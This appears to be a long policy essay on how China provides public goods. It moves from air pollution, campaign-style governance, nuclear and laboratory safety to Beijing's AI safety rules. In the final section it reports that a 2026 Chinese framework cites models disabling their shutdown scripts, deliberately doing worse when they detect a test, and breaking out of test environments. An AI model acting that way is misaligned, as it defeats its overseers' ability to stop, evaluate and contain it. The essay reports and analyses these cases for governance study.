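The basic model of selectorate theory already takes into account that leaders benefit from public goods, and it still predicts few expensive ones. Defenders of the theory therefore can't explain the action plan just by pointing out that the Politburo breathes Beijing's air. Government researchers expected the plan to require about 1.7 trillion yuan of investment over five years, or roughly 0.5% of GDP. Leaders also had a much cheaper way to protect themselves. In 2011 a Chinese manufacturer was advertising that its air purifiers cleaned the air in Zhongnanhai, the compound where China's leaders work.

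The tax motive is not much more convincing, because closing boilers, mills and mines reduced local revenue immediately.

Public opinion fits the timing better. The smog predated the reliable numbers, which were new in 2011, and the government changed its policy soon after millions of city residents could check the air on their phones. Fear of protest probably played some part, since residents of several cities had demonstrated against planned chemical and metal plants in 2011 and 2012. But people mostly complained about smog online, and if leaders had only wanted to calm them down, they could have relaxed their efforts once the worst was over. Instead, PM2.5 kept falling for more than a decade. That suggests leaders expected the public to keep judging them on air quality, as the performance legitimacy explanation predicts.

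But China's leaders did not want the public to direct the campaign. In early 2015 *Under the Dome*, a documentary about smog by the journalist Chai Jing, drew well over 100 million views in a few days. The environment minister praised it, but censors removed it within about a week.

The case is an imperfect test because other things changed at the same time. Xi and Li took office between November 2012 and March 2013. China also had more steel and coal capacity than it could use, which made closures less costly. The ministry's new powers and budget gave it its own reasons to continue.

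Soil pollution is a useful comparison because people cannot see it and had no independent readings of it. The government surveyed the country's soil from 2005 to 2013 and at first refused a lawyer's request for the results, calling them a state secret. A summary published in 2014 showed that 19% of farmland samples exceeded the pollution limits. A national plan followed only in 2016, and its main aim for farmland was to make most of the contaminated land safe to use by 2020, not to clean it. Soil is slower and more expensive to clean than air, which explains some of the difference. But the contrast also fits the idea that leaders respond most strongly to harms the public can observe.

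## Government by campaign

The rush to replace coal stoves in 2017 was campaign-style governance, in which the state suspends routine administration to concentrate people and money on one goal for a limited time. Routine regulation works through permits, standards and permanent inspectors, who apply the same rules every year. Cadre evaluation is also permanent, and it covers dozens of tasks at once. In a campaign, superiors tell officials to put one task first until it is finished.

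Campaigns suit some goals much better than others, which may help explain why China provides some public goods so well and others so badly.

### How a campaign works

The central environmental inspections of 2016 and 2017 followed the usual steps of a campaign. A campaign begins with a signal from the top, which in this case came in July 2015, when a party body chaired by Xi approved the inspection plan. Leaders then usually set up a special leading group senior enough to overrule ministries and provinces. The inspection teams had similar authority. According to Feng, Cheng and colleagues (2023), in *Campaign-style governance of air pollution in China?*, serving or recently retired ministers and provincial leaders led the teams.

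Campaigns borrow most of their staff from other offices. *Missionaries of the Party* (Perry 2021) describes how the party has sent out temporary "work teams" of this kind since the land reform of the early Communist years. The sociologist Xueguang Zhou saw the practice during the 2008 Olympics, as he describes in *Campaign-Style Mobilization as a Mechanism of Governance in China*. The province he was studying sent officials to every township in areas around Beijing, and county leaders sent others to every village. They stayed for months to prevent unrest.

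Campaign deadlines are short and public. The environmental inspectors typically spent a month in each province, which then had 30 working days to submit a plan for fixing the problems the inspectors found. The first round produced more than 135,000 complaints and 29,000 cases. Fines came to 1.43 billion yuan, or about 49,000 yuan per case, which is little for a large factory. The authorities also detained 1,527 people.

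After that the teams go home, the borrowed officials return to their own jobs, and routine administration resumes.

### Vaccines, snails and sparrows

Some of the party's first campaigns were about health. Between 1950 and 1952, health workers gave 512 million smallpox vaccinations in a country of about 600 million people, according to *Communicable disease control in China*. China's last outbreak was in 1960, 20 years before the world was free of the disease. In 1952, during the Korean War, the government accused the United States of germ warfare and launched the Patriotic Health Campaign, in which ordinary people cleared rubbish and killed flies and rats. Because they worked unpaid, the campaign was one of the cheap public goods that selectorate theory allows.

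Schistosomiasis was harder to eliminate. The parasite that causes it lives in freshwater snails and enters people through the skin. In the 1950s it infected more than ten million people in China. Mao called for its elimination in 1955, and the party set up a nine-member leading group. Villagers drained ditches and buried the snails. In 1958 Mao wrote a poem celebrating the first county to declare itself free of the disease, but a national survey in 1989 found about 1.6 million people infected. The historian Miriam Gross concludes from local archives that villagers often resisted the snail drives and the campaign eventually succeeded because doctors treated the sick.

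Infant mortality fell from at least 200 per thousand births in 1949 to 48 in 1977, according to *Extending access to essential services against constraints*. *An exploration of China's mortality decline under Mao* (2014) describes the rise in life expectancy between 1950 and 1980 as the fastest sustained increase on record anywhere. It compares provinces and finds that public health campaigns and increased schooling together were associated with 55% to 70% of the fall in deaths among infants and children under five.

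That is the best available estimate, but it does not separate the effect of the campaigns from that of the permanent health services the state was also building. By 1957 more than two-thirds of counties had an epidemic prevention station or a centre for a specific disease.

The campaign against sparrows was a disaster. In 1955 Mao put them on a list of four pests, with rats, flies and mosquitoes, because farmers complained that they ate grain. But sparrows feed their young largely on insects, many of which damage crops. The biologist Zhu Xi warned that Frederick the Great of Prussia had tried to eliminate sparrows in 1744, suffered outbreaks of pests and had to import new birds. Mao went ahead anyway. In 1958 and 1959, people killed about two billion sparrows, smashing nests and banging pots to keep the birds in the air until they dropped from exhaustion.

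*Campaigning for Extinction* (Frank, Wang and colleagues, 2025) estimates the damage. Nobody had counted sparrows before the campaign, so the paper uses an ecological model to predict how well each county suited them. Before 1958, suitability had no relation to harvests. Afterwards, an increase of one standard deviation in suitability was associated with an extra loss of 5.3% for rice and 8.7% for wheat. Sweet potatoes, which grow underground where these insects do less harm, did better in the same counties. The state nevertheless raised grain quotas in places that had lost more sparrows, apparently because it expected larger harvests there.

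They calculate that killing sparrows caused about a fifth of the national fall in crop yields and nearly two million of the famine deaths. The contrast between grain and sweet potatoes is good evidence that insects were responsible. The national totals are less certain because they are extrapolated from differences between counties. The two million deaths overlap with those that Meng and colleagues attribute to inflexible quotas.

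In March 1960, after scientists at the Chinese Academy of Sciences had protested again, Mao replaced sparrows with bedbugs on the list.

Officials could measure their progress in the smallpox and sparrow campaigns by counting vaccinations and dead sparrows. The vaccinations reduced smallpox, as intended. Killing sparrows was meant to increase the grain supply but reduced it, which nobody could see until the insects arrived the following year.

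### Why leaders keep using campaigns

In 1978 Deng told officials to rely on the masses but not to launch campaigns. *From Mass Campaigns to Managed Campaigns*, by Perry, argues that Deng's successors launched them anyway under other names. Population control still relied on campaign methods, as did the response to SARS. The programme to build a "new socialist countryside", announced in 2005, reused a slogan from the 1950s. Perry calls such efforts "managed campaigns" because they draw on a wider range of methods than Mao's did. In 1997 a party journal reported that the "cry" among some villagers for a return to mass campaigns was sometimes intense, partly because they hoped outsiders would come and discipline corrupt local officials.

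Zhou's explanation starts from the same problem of controlling officials. A country as large and varied as China needs local officials who can adapt policies to local conditions. But the more freedom they have, the less their superiors know what they are doing. If leaders tighten control, they stifle the local problem-solving they depend on. Zhou considers this tension permanent. Leaders therefore leave officials to their routines most of the time, then use a campaign to regain control when a crisis exposes a failure or when they want to change direction.

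His main example dates from 1768, when rumours spread that sorcerers were stealing people's souls. Local officials investigated and correctly concluded that the cases were isolated. The emperor suspected them of covering up a rebellion and launched a campaign to find its leaders. Officials who had thought the cases isolated now joined the hunt, because it was dangerous to express doubt. By November it was clear that there was no rebellion, and the emperor called off the search. The campaign made officials obey him, but it also made their reports less truthful.

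Zhou thinks campaigns end because officials go too far, settle scores and pursue their own interests, so leaders eventually return to routine government. He also expects campaigns to become less effective if leaders use them too often.

The theory explains well why campaigns recur under very different rulers. But a country's size can't be the only reason for them. South Korea, which is far smaller, also ran a rural modernisation campaign in the 1970s, while India and the United States are large but rely on such campaigns much less. The important difference may be that few rules protect Chinese officials from their superiors, a point Zhou also stresses.

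In *Embracing Uncertainty*, Heilmann and Perry instead trace China's way of making policy to the revolution. For more than two decades before 1949, the Communists fought stronger enemies across very different parts of China. They learned to set goals centrally, let local units find their own methods, and copy whatever worked. Heilmann and Perry call this a "guerrilla policy style" and contrast its readiness to push ahead and seize opportunities with the way constitutional governments try to anticipate and regulate problems. They argue that this style helped China adapt after Mao, while the Soviet Union and Eastern Europe, with similar Communist institutions, failed to adapt. The rural pension and medical schemes fit this account, since Beijing tried them in selected counties before extending them.

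Vietnam fits it too, since its party also won power through a long guerrilla war and later reformed the economy. North Korea fits badly, because Kim Il Sung had also been a guerrilla commander, although Soviet forces put him in power. Heilmann and Perry acknowledge that the same style could serve destructive or productive ends, depending on the leadership and its ideology. The style therefore helps explain how China's leaders could change policy quickly, but not why they chose to spend on the public. Heilmann and Perry also warn that leaders who pursue a single goal pay little attention to harms that emerge slowly, such as environmental damage or the shortage of girls that followed birth control.

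### What happens when a campaign ends

Air pollution provides the best evidence on how long the effects of campaigns last, because researchers can measure it every day. For the 2008 Olympics, Beijing took half of its cars off the road, and many large factories in the city stopped production for two months. These and earlier measures cost more than $10 billion. China ran similar campaigns for the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC) summit in 2014, a military parade in 2015 and the G20 summit in Hangzhou in 2016.

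| Drive | Measure | During | Afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Olympics, 2008 | Beijing's official pollution index | 55, down from 109 in 2000–01 | Average of 82 over the next 13 months |
| APEC summit, 2014 | PM2.5 in Beijing | Down about 60% | Back to the earlier level |
| Military parade, 2015 | PM2.5 in Beijing | Down about 60% | Back to nearly the earlier level |
| G20 summit, 2016 | PM2.5 in Hangzhou | Down 12% | Back to the earlier level |
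| Environmental inspections | Sulphur dioxide from coal power plants | Down 25–27% | Back to the earlier level in about two months |

*The promise of Beijing* (Chen, Jin and colleagues, 2013), the source of the Olympic index, also compared Beijing with 28 other cities to allow for national trends. It found that 60% of the improvement had gone by the end of October 2009. Estimates of how much lasted in the long run differ. A comparison with Tianjin suggests that several years later Beijing's pollution was still 13% to 19% lower than it would otherwise have been.

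The figures for the summits and the parade come from Wen, Ma and colleagues (2024), in *Combined short-term and long-term emission controls improve air quality sustainably in China*. PM2.5 rose by 156% after the APEC summit, which brought it back to about its starting level, since reversing a 60% fall takes a 150% rise. Part of that rebound was seasonal, because Beijing turns on its winter heating in mid-November, days after the summit ended.

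Wen and colleagues defend these expensive clean-ups by arguing that a few weeks of blue sky persuaded people that pollution could be beaten. This is plausible, but their own data show no sign that the clean-ups made pollution fall faster in the long run. They attribute the lasting fall of about 54% in Beijing's PM2.5 between 2013 and 2020 to sustained policies, chiefly the 2013 action plan and its successor.

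The power plant figures come from Karplus and Wu (2019), in *Crackdowns in Hierarchies*. While the inspectors were in town, plants cut both their emissions and their electricity output. Afterwards they generated more than before, presumably to make up for lost sales. A manager can reverse such cuts more easily than he can reopen a furnace that the government has demolished.

Studies of whole cities find smaller effects. Feng and colleagues examined 285 cities and estimated that the central inspections improved the overall air quality index by only about 3%, a result barely distinguishable from chance. The index then began to worsen. They also found lasting reductions in sulphur dioxide and PM10. But *Does the “Miracle Drug” of Environmental Governance Really Improve Air Quality?* finds that the inspections had no significant effect on sulphur dioxide, and suggests that Beijing's regular assessment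 of local governments may do more to improve air quality.

Some campaigns last longer and become partly routine. *Recentralization and the long-lasting effect of campaign-style enforcement* studied cities whose leaders the environment ministry had summoned for a reprimand between 2014 and 2016. It found that the effect could last beyond the short term when the central government had real, not just formal, authority over the matter.

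Repeated campaigns can also weaken routine regulation. *Governance by uncertainty* (van der Kamp, 2023) describes a state that invests in stable rules but also launches sudden campaigns that overstep its own laws. A factory owner has less reason to buy filters if he expects officials to close his plant in the next campaign whether or not he obeys the rules.

### Goals that campaigns suit

A campaign works best when officials can see the goal, count their progress and finish the job. Eradicating smallpox met these conditions, and so did the targeted poverty campaign, which had a list of households and a deadline. Eliminating schistosomiasis did not, because the snails that carry it return to ditches that nobody maintains. In early 2020, zero-COVID looked like a job that could be finished, but China could not finish it alone.

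Campaigns are much less suited to rare dangers that need steady attention. Suppose a type of disaster has a 2% chance of happening each year if officials neglect it and a 1% chance if they take constant care. Over ten years, careless officials have an 82% chance of avoiding disaster and careful ones have a 90% chance. Superiors can hardly tell the two groups apart by results, so they will probably count inspections or training sessions instead. If a yearly drive halves the risk for three months, the annual risk falls only from 2% to 1.75%, even though the drive may produce thousands of inspection reports. Leaders also tend to launch campaigns after a crisis, so a danger that has not yet caused a crisis may never get even a campaign.

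China's reservoirs show how mass campaigns can go wrong. Between 1958 and 1960, campaigns reportedly brought 1.1 million hectares under irrigation, a result officials could measure. But Michel Oksenberg, a political scientist whose research Perry cites, concluded that the irrigation campaign of 1957 and 1958 set back the development of China's water resources because it corrupted reporting and devalued technical expertise. The hydrologist Chen Xing lost his post after warning that reservoirs in Henan had too few sluice gates to release floodwater. In August 1975 a typhoon brought extreme rain to the province, and 62 dams failed. The official death toll was about 26,000.

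A campaign can reduce such a danger for longer if it creates a permanent body with its own staff and budget. The epidemic prevention stations of the 1950s, for example, could watch for new outbreaks long after the mass vaccinations had ended. But these bodies can still lose staff and attention for months when leaders launch a campaign about something else.

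## Safety against rare accidents: nuclear power and laboratories

A reactor meltdown or an escaped virus can harm people of any rank, so preventing one is a public good in selectorate theory's sense. Prevention is also a harder test of a government than roads or clean air. The government must pay for inspectors and backup pumps and accept delays now, yet if no accident happens, it is hard to tell whether the precautions worked or the country was lucky. A leader who wants the public to judge him by results therefore has little reason to pay for precautions until an accident has frightened people.

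China seems to have done much better with nuclear power than with laboratories.

### A regulator older than the reactors

China set up the National Nuclear Safety Administration (NNSA) in 1984, seven years before its first nuclear power station produced electricity. The agency licenses each plant in stages, from the choice of site to operation, and also licenses the staff who run the reactors.

The nuclear regulator is only partly independent. It belongs to the Ministry of Ecology and Environment, which is separate from the agencies that plan and promote nuclear power. But the regulator's head is a vice-minister, the same rank as the head of China National Nuclear Corporation, one of the main operators. Chinese officials cannot easily give orders to others of equal rank.

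In January 2011 the State Council's research office proposed putting the NNSA directly under the State Council, according to *Nuclear Power in China*, a guide from the World Nuclear Association, the industry's trade body. The office also said that most countries employed 30 to 40 regulators per reactor. The NNSA had about 1,000 staff, paid them less than the industry did, and would need more than four times as many by 2020 for the reactors China then planned. The NNSA is still part of the environment ministry.

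### After Fukushima

Two months later, on 11 March 2011, an earthquake and tsunami struck the Fukushima plant in Japan, where three reactors melted down. On 16 March the State Council stopped approving new reactors and ordered safety checks of every plant. Work continued on most of the 26 reactors already under construction. Approvals resumed in October 2012.

By then the government had adopted a new safety plan, in which it committed to international standards and admitted that China's mix of reactor types was hard to manage. It aimed to prevent any accident at level 3 or above on the seven-level international scale. It also favoured newer reactor designs, delayed plants on inland rivers for years and cut its 2020 capacity target to 58 gigawatts, from earlier projections of 70 to 80. Under the plan, improving 41 reactors would cost an estimated 80 billion yuan by 2015. That is roughly 0.03%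 of GDP a year, far less than the 0.5% that government researchers expected the air pollution plan to cost.

One of the two laws that followed was the nuclear safety law, in force since January 2018. It makes operators fully responsible for safety and requires them and the regulator to publish safety information. While China was drafting the law, experts from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) urged it to guarantee the regulator's independence.

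The Atomic Energy Law, which had been in the legislature's plans since the 1990s, took effect in January 2026. According to NPC Observer's *Atomic Energy Law of the People's Republic of China*, its main drafters were the industry ministry and the China Atomic Energy Authority, so the agencies that promote nuclear power helped write the law's safety rules. CGTN (2026) reports that the law requires "defence in depth", or several layers of protection, so that one failure does not cause an accident.

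### How much the clean record proves

In September 2026 China had 64 operable reactors and 37 under construction, according to bne IntelliNews' *Nuclear generation hits fresh record as Asia drives expansion* (2026). The government wants 110 gigawatts of capacity by 2030, up from about 62 at the end of 2025. The World Nuclear Association says no Chinese nuclear incident has exceeded level 2 on the International Nuclear Event Scale.

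This record is reassuring but is weak evidence about the risk of meltdowns. China's reactors have operated for a combined total of roughly 700 years. The world's reactors have operated for about 20,000, with five meltdowns at large power stations: one at Three Mile Island, one at Chernobyl and three at Fukushima. At that rate, a country would have an 84% chance of operating reactors for a combined 700 years without a meltdown. If its reactors were five times as likely to melt down, the chance would still be 42%. A fleet of 100 reactors with the world's average record would have a meltdown about once every 40 years.

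The IAEA's reviews of China's regulatory system in 2010, 2016 and 2025 provide some further evidence. The latest team had 24 members and stayed for 12 days. According to the IAEA (2025), its leader, formerly Britain's chief nuclear inspector, called the regulator, the NNSA, capable and independent. But the team also recommended that the NNSA document how it plans inspections, set up a full programme to oversee safety culture and clarify how it would protect people in an emergency. These are basic tasks for an agency more than 40 years old. The team warned that the NNSA must also hire many more people as the industry grows.

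IAEA reviews take place at the host government's request, and the IAEA (2010) says they are neither inspections nor audits. They can show whether a country has sensible rules and competent officials, but they are unlikely to find a fault that an operator is hiding.

An incident at the Taishan plant in Guangdong shows how much outsiders depend on leaked information. In June 2021 CNN reported that Framatome, a French company that helped build the plant, had warned the American government of an "imminent radiological threat". Gas from damaged fuel rods had built up in a reactor's cooling water. Two days later Chinese officials said that about five of more than 60,000 rods had damaged casings and that no radiation had escaped. The damage was probably minor. But the plant's French co-owner said it would have shut down such a reactor in France, while the Chinese operator kept the reactor running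 for another six weeks.

### Why Beijing might take nuclear safety seriously

A few state companies own China's reactors. After a serious accident the state would lose the plant, pay for the clean-up and probably have to stop building others. The Fukushima accident had already interrupted China's programme, even though it happened in Japan. Even a ruler with very few supporters would therefore have a financial reason to prevent accidents, much as the tax motive gives him a reason to build some roads.

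Foreign suppliers also brought their standards. China developed its reactors largely from French and American designs, and the NNSA adopted some American rules. China now exports reactors, which would be hard to sell after an accident at home.

The public has some influence too. Protesters in Jiangmen in 2013 and Lianyungang in 2016 got local governments to drop or suspend plans for nuclear fuel facilities. But people can object to a proposed site much more easily than they can judge how well a running reactor is maintained.

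State ownership can also make accidents harder to detect. The same government owns the reactors, regulates them and controls the press, and it would be embarrassed by any failure.

### The SARS escape of 2004

In April 2004 SARS returned to Beijing from a China CDC laboratory. According to Liang, Zhao and colleagues (2006) in *Severe Acute Respiratory Syndrome*, the most likely cause was that researchers in a high-security laboratory treated the virus with chemicals to kill it but never tested whether the method worked, and colleagues who normally studied diarrhoea viruses then used the material in an ordinary laboratory.

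Two researchers fell ill in February, and nobody raised the alarm. A student fell ill on 25 March, but doctors took about four weeks to identify SARS. By then she had infected her mother, who died, and a nurse, who infected five more people. Another researcher caught the virus separately, which brought the total to 11 cases. Once officials knew what had happened, they quarantined more than 860 people and ended the outbreak within a month.

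China had classified laboratories by risk since 1985, according to *China's regulatory regime for medical biotechnology*, and had a warning in 2003, when researchers in Singapore and Taiwan caught SARS at work. China CDC's director resigned in the summer of 2004, and that November the State Council issued detailed regulations on laboratory safety. *Mining and quantitative evaluation of the laboratory biosafety policy in China* counts 137 policies on the subject between 1988 and 2024, very few of them from before 2003.

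### The Lanzhou leak

The regulations did not prevent a much larger accident in the north-western city of Lanzhou. In July and August 2019, a state-owned animal vaccine plant used expired disinfectant, and live *Brucella* bacteria escaped in its exhaust. The bacteria cause brucellosis, which rarely kills but can bring fever and joint pain for years.

Caixin's *Lanzhou Brucellosis Leak Claims More Than 10,000 Victims* (2020) reports that the company at first covered up the leak. Officials disclosed it only on 26 December. They said about 200 people had antibodies and that the bacteria would leave the body within six months. In September 2020 a Caixin investigation showed that the outbreak was far larger, and the city confirmed more than 3,000 infections the next day. By the end of November the city had found 10,528 infections among about 70,000 people tested, and thousands had missed the best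 time for treatment.

The first people to accept compensation received about 7,450 yuan each. Eight company executives received warnings or other punishments, including removal from their posts, according to Sixth Tone's *Lanzhou Brucellosis Patients to Receive Payouts From Factory*.

There had been a warning here too. *Epidemiological indicators of accidental laboratory-origin outbreaks* (Dhawan, Pan-ngum and colleagues, 2026) reports that 51 animal health workers in the same province tested positive in 2017 after an incident involving another *Brucella* vaccine. In December 2020, weeks after Lanzhou announced its final count, 61 workers tested positive at a vaccine company in Chongqing, so the scandal had evidently not made other plants safe. But such accidents are not unique to China. The paper also lists 70 escapes worldwide since 1901, including a leak of foot-and-mouth virus from a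 British research site in 2007.

### Rules and enforcement since 2020

The legislature reviewed the first draft of a Biosecurity Law in October 2019, before COVID-19 and before the public knew about Lanzhou. One likely reason was the scandal over He Jiankui, a scientist who had announced in November 2018 the birth of gene-edited babies. The law passed in October 2020 and took effect in April 2021. It provides for a single national standard for laboratories that handle dangerous microbes and requires permission for the riskiest biotechnology research.

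The Jamestown Foundation's *China's New Biosecurity Law Gives Limited Insight into Government Priorities* criticises the law for not clearly defining laboratory safety procedures. Cao's *China's evolving biosafety/biosecurity legislations* (2021) also finds Chinese regulation far from adequate.

Later rules specified who approves high-risk laboratory work. Laboratories have four biosafety levels, of which level 4 is the strictest. Under the National Health Commission's *Administrative Measures for the Approval of Laboratory Activities* (2025), level 4 laboratories need national approval to work with highly dangerous human pathogens. Level 3 laboratories need national approval to handle the most dangerous class, but provinces can approve their other high-risk work.

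The bigger problem is probably carrying out the rules. In 2019 Yuan Zhiming, director of the level 4 laboratory in Wuhan, wrote that some Chinese high-security laboratories had little or no money for routine operation and that most lacked specialised safety managers. *The study of biosafety risk identification and analysis for facilities* still describes a shortage of specialists in level 3 laboratories. Cisema, a consultancy, reported in 2024 that some animal-disease laboratories were running unauthorised experiments or expanding without telling regulators.

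### What is known about Wuhan

Doctors first recognised COVID-19 in Wuhan, where the Wuhan Institute of Virology had studied coronaviruses related to SARS for years. Its scientists have said they did some of this work at biosafety level 2, which offers much less protection than level 3. A second laboratory, run by the city's disease-control centre, moved to a site near the Huanan seafood market in early December 2019.

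None of this shows that a laboratory caused the pandemic. Investigators found traces of the virus at market stalls that sold wild animals, but either infected animals or infected people could have left those traces. Nobody has identified an animal that passed the virus to humans.

The institute's safety record is disputed. American intelligence agencies judged in 2023 that some of its researchers probably had not always taken adequate precautions with SARS-like viruses, but the agencies knew of no specific accident that could have started the pandemic. The institute says that its staff tested negative for antibodies and that it did not have the virus before the outbreak. According to Dhawan and colleagues, the WHO's advisory group considers natural spread from animals the best-supported explanation but cannot exclude a laboratory accident, because it has not received all the information it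 requested. China could help settle the safety question by releasing laboratory records and staff health data, whatever they showed about the virus's origin.

### Why reactors are easier to watch

China had operating reactors at only 18 sites in mid-2026, according to The Tribune's *China's nuclear generation capacity increased by 87% in a decade* (2026). In contrast, the science ministry had approved construction of three biosafety level 4 laboratories and 88 at level 3 by 2021, though Global Times noted that there was no complete official list.

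| | Nuclear power | Laboratories and vaccine plants |
|---|---|---|
| Owners | A few state companies | Universities, institutes, hospitals, government agencies and companies |
| Main supervisors | One national regulator | Health and agriculture authorities at several levels |
| Outside checks | Foreign experts, by invitation | No regular international inspection |
| First sign of an accident | Radiation, which instruments can detect even in other countries | Illness, which doctors may mistake for an ordinary infection |
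| Likely effect on other sites | Safety checks and a halt to approvals | Often none |

The lack of outside checks on laboratories is a worldwide problem. *Biorisk Management in High-Containment Laboratories* finds no binding international oversight and no complete international register. It also reports that nearly half of the world's roughly 3,500 level 3 laboratories are in the United States.

Local supervision also makes laboratory safety harder to enforce in China. Under the 2025 rules, health authorities at county level and above supervise safety at level 3 and 4 laboratories. A county office can hardly overrule a national research institute, and it answers to local leaders who may prefer to keep an accident quiet, as Lanzhou's leaders did. The nuclear regulator, by contrast, has regional offices that report to Beijing.

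### Before the accident or after it?

Beijing has usually tightened laboratory rules after accidents at home. It issued new regulations within seven months of the SARS escape, although the infections in Singapore and Taiwan had already shown the danger. In nuclear power, by contrast, it acted within days of a foreign accident.

The visibility of the accidents probably explains much of the difference. Television showed the explosions at Fukushima around the world, and people in China emptied shops of iodised salt, believing it would protect them from radiation. The infections in Singapore and Taiwan had spread to nobody else, so they caused no comparable alarm. Beijing also had a large nuclear construction programme to protect in 2011, while an accident in one laboratory did not threaten the others.

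But fear of a recent disaster is only part of the explanation. China created its nuclear regulator before it had a power reactor, and began drafting the Biosecurity Law before the pandemic. Officials and experts had put prevention on the agenda early in both cases, much as they had with rural pensions. Approving a law or an agency in advance seems to have been easier than getting hundreds of separate laboratories to pay for safety every year.

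## What the explanations predict about AI risk, and what Beijing has done

People could use advanced AI to attack power grids or design weapons. Humans could also lose control of an AI system, leaving them unable to stop or correct it. Preventing these harms is a public good in selectorate theory's sense. It resembles reactor and laboratory safety more than roads or clean air, because the worst accidents are rare and successful precautions have no visible result.

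A government invests in reducing AI risk when it gives something up to do so. It can pay for safety research and staff, make developers pass tests before releasing a model, require them to report incidents, or accept slower development. Speeches and strategy documents are weaker evidence of investment because they require little sacrifice.

### What each explanation predicts

Without amendments, selectorate theory predicts that a ruler with few supporters will protect himself and them, and spend little on everyone else. Loss of control is an unusual case because an AI system that no human could stop would threaten the General Secretary's power too, and he could not shut it out as the leaders' air purifiers shut out smog. So even the basic theory is consistent with him paying for prevention if he believes in the danger and prevention is cheap.

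The tax motive gives the Chinese state a reason to support AI safety measures that protect growth. Suppose an AI disaster would cost the state a tenth of its yearly revenue of about 22 trillion yuan, and a safety programme lowers the chance of one by one percentage point a year. The programme is then worth up to 22 billion yuan a year to the treasury. But if the programme also makes the economy 1% smaller, the state loses about 220 billion yuan a year, and the tax motive becomes a reason to reject it.

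| Explanation | What Beijing should favour | What it should neglect |
|---|---|---|
| Basic selectorate theory | Protecting the leader and his coalition | Expensive safety for the public |
| Tax revenue | Safety that protects growth, such as defending banks and power grids | Safety that slows growth |
| Performance legitimacy | Action on harms that people notice | Dangers that people cannot see |
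| Fear of protest | Action on harms that could cause unrest, such as job losses | Harms to people who cannot organise |
| Cadre evaluation | Whatever superiors can count, such as tests and registrations | Work without measurable results |
| Campaign-style governance | A huge effort after an accident | Steady prevention before one |
| Insiders who can dismiss the leader | Caution, if they can still restrain him | Caution, if they no longer can |
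| Policy communities | Proposals that officials and experts have ready | Problems that no experts have taken up |

Several of these predictions overlap. Performance legitimacy and fear of protest both predict action on visible harms, and differ only when the victims are unlikely to protest. Basic selectorate theory and fear of protest both predict that Beijing will control what AI systems write about politics. The tax motive predicts a refusal to slow down, but so does rivalry with the United States.

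### Three safety frameworks

Beijing's fullest account of AI risk is the AI Safety Governance Framework. A standards committee called TC260 writes it under the guidance of the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the internet regulator, and has published a new version every September since 2024.

In the first version of the framework, TC260 did not rule out that future AI might obtain resources, copy itself, become self-aware and compete with humans for control, according to The Straits Times' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026). In 2025 TC260 added that loss of control could follow a sudden leap in AI's intelligence, and made preventing it a principle of the framework. Wang Yingchun, a researcher at the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory, wrote on the regulator's website that the framework was meant to protect national security, social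 stability and humanity's long-term survival, China Daily reported.

By September 2026 the danger was no longer only hypothetical. TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026) cites industry reports of models that disabled their shutdown scripts, deliberately did worse once they detected a test, and broke out of test environments into real systems. It warns that AI may come to improve itself in ways that people can neither foresee nor control, and calls for work on shared norms for catastrophic risks.

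TC260 also calls promoting innovation the "first priority" and lists foreign export controls on chips and software as a risk. Including export controls makes more sense in Chinese, where *anquan* means both safety and security.

Developers do not have to follow the framework, but regulators may use it as a benchmark, legal scholar Wen Yuheng said in an interview published as China Daily's *Safety framework covering AI agent risks necessary* (2026). Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks* similarly describes the first version as a toolbox that served as preparation for more detailed rules.

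### What developers have to do

The main binding rules date from 2023 and cover services that generate text, images or other content for the Chinese public. If a service could influence public opinion, its provider must carry out a security assessment and register with CAC, which can suspend services that break the rules. TC260's technical requirements for the assessment list 31 risks in five groups. The first group is largely political and includes content that incites people to overthrow the state.

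The test's results are easy to count. A provider needs at least 2,000 test questions, and a model passes if at least 90% of a sample of its answers are acceptable and it refuses at least 95% of the questions that it should not answer. But the test mostly checks a model's words rather than the actions that could lead to loss of control. The 2023 rules also exempt systems that a company does not offer to the public, so a laboratory could run a dangerous model internally without any assessment.

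In July 2026 a research centre under the industry ministry began recruiting companies to help build a separate safety benchmark. Its six dimensions are content safety, value alignment, robustness, fairness, privacy protection and trustworthiness (Chen, 2026, *China works on AI safety benchmark as regulators target large model risks*). None is specifically about loss of control, although value alignment could touch on it. The benchmark will cover 31 risks in five categories, the same numbers as in TC260's list, so it will probably test for much the same risks.

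CAC and other agencies came closer to the problem in May 2026, when they issued guidelines on AI agents, which carry out tasks with little supervision. The Straits Times reports that the guidelines list "operational loss of control" as a risk, tell developers to improve how they detect and block improper behaviour, and leave final decisions to users. But the guidelines carry no penalties of their own, because under Chinese law only statutes and formal regulations can create administrative penalties. Standards may make the guidelines more specific. Concordia AI's *China bans AI partners for minors and lays out AI agent threats* describes a report that proposes eight standards, six of them within one to two years, on subjects such as security testing and how agents work together.

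Beijing's rules on human-like AI show how it handles a harm that parents can see. According to Scientific American, the government published draft rules in December 2025 and accepted comments until 25 January 2026. The draft required providers to remind people to take a break after two hours of continuous use. Within months, Beijing banned AI partners for minors.

China's rules on reporting AI incidents are partly binding. Since November 2025, organisations that run computer networks have had to report serious cybersecurity incidents within hours, and operators of critical infrastructure within one hour. An AI-assisted attack would count, but an AI agent that deceived its developer without disrupting a network might not. TC260 also published voluntary guidelines in September 2025 for grading and responding to AI incidents, according to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #23*.

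| Measure | Legal force | Who applies it | Does it cover loss of control? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rules on generative AI (2023) | Binding | CAC and other ministries | No |
| AI article in the Cybersecurity Law (2025) | Binding, but adds no duties for developers | The state in general | Not by name |
| Safety frameworks (2024–2026) | Voluntary | Regulators, as a benchmark | Yes |
| Guidelines on agents (May 2026) | No penalties of their own | CAC and other agencies | Yes |
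| Industry ministry benchmark | In development | The ministry's research centre | Not among its six dimensions |
| Ban on AI partners for minors (2026) | Binding | CAC | No |

The article on AI in China's Cybersecurity Law commits the state to supporting AI research and strengthening "risk monitoring, assessment, and security supervision", in the University of Hong Kong's translation. Concordia AI, a Chinese AI safety organisation, regards the article mainly as a policy signal.

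So far, only documents that do not bind developers discuss loss of control. That could soon change. AiSeek's *China prepares AI safety rules spanning development to deployment* (2026), a summary of press reports, describes an announcement in early November that officials are preparing safety standards for AI systems from development to use, along with legislation on data, computing power, algorithms and important applications. Officials also promised to monitor job losses and protect the workers affected. They gave no timetable.

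### Money and staff

Nobody seems to have published figures for how much the Chinese state spends on reducing AI risk or how many people it employs to do so. Britain, by comparison, gave the body that became its AI Security Institute an initial £100 million in 2023.

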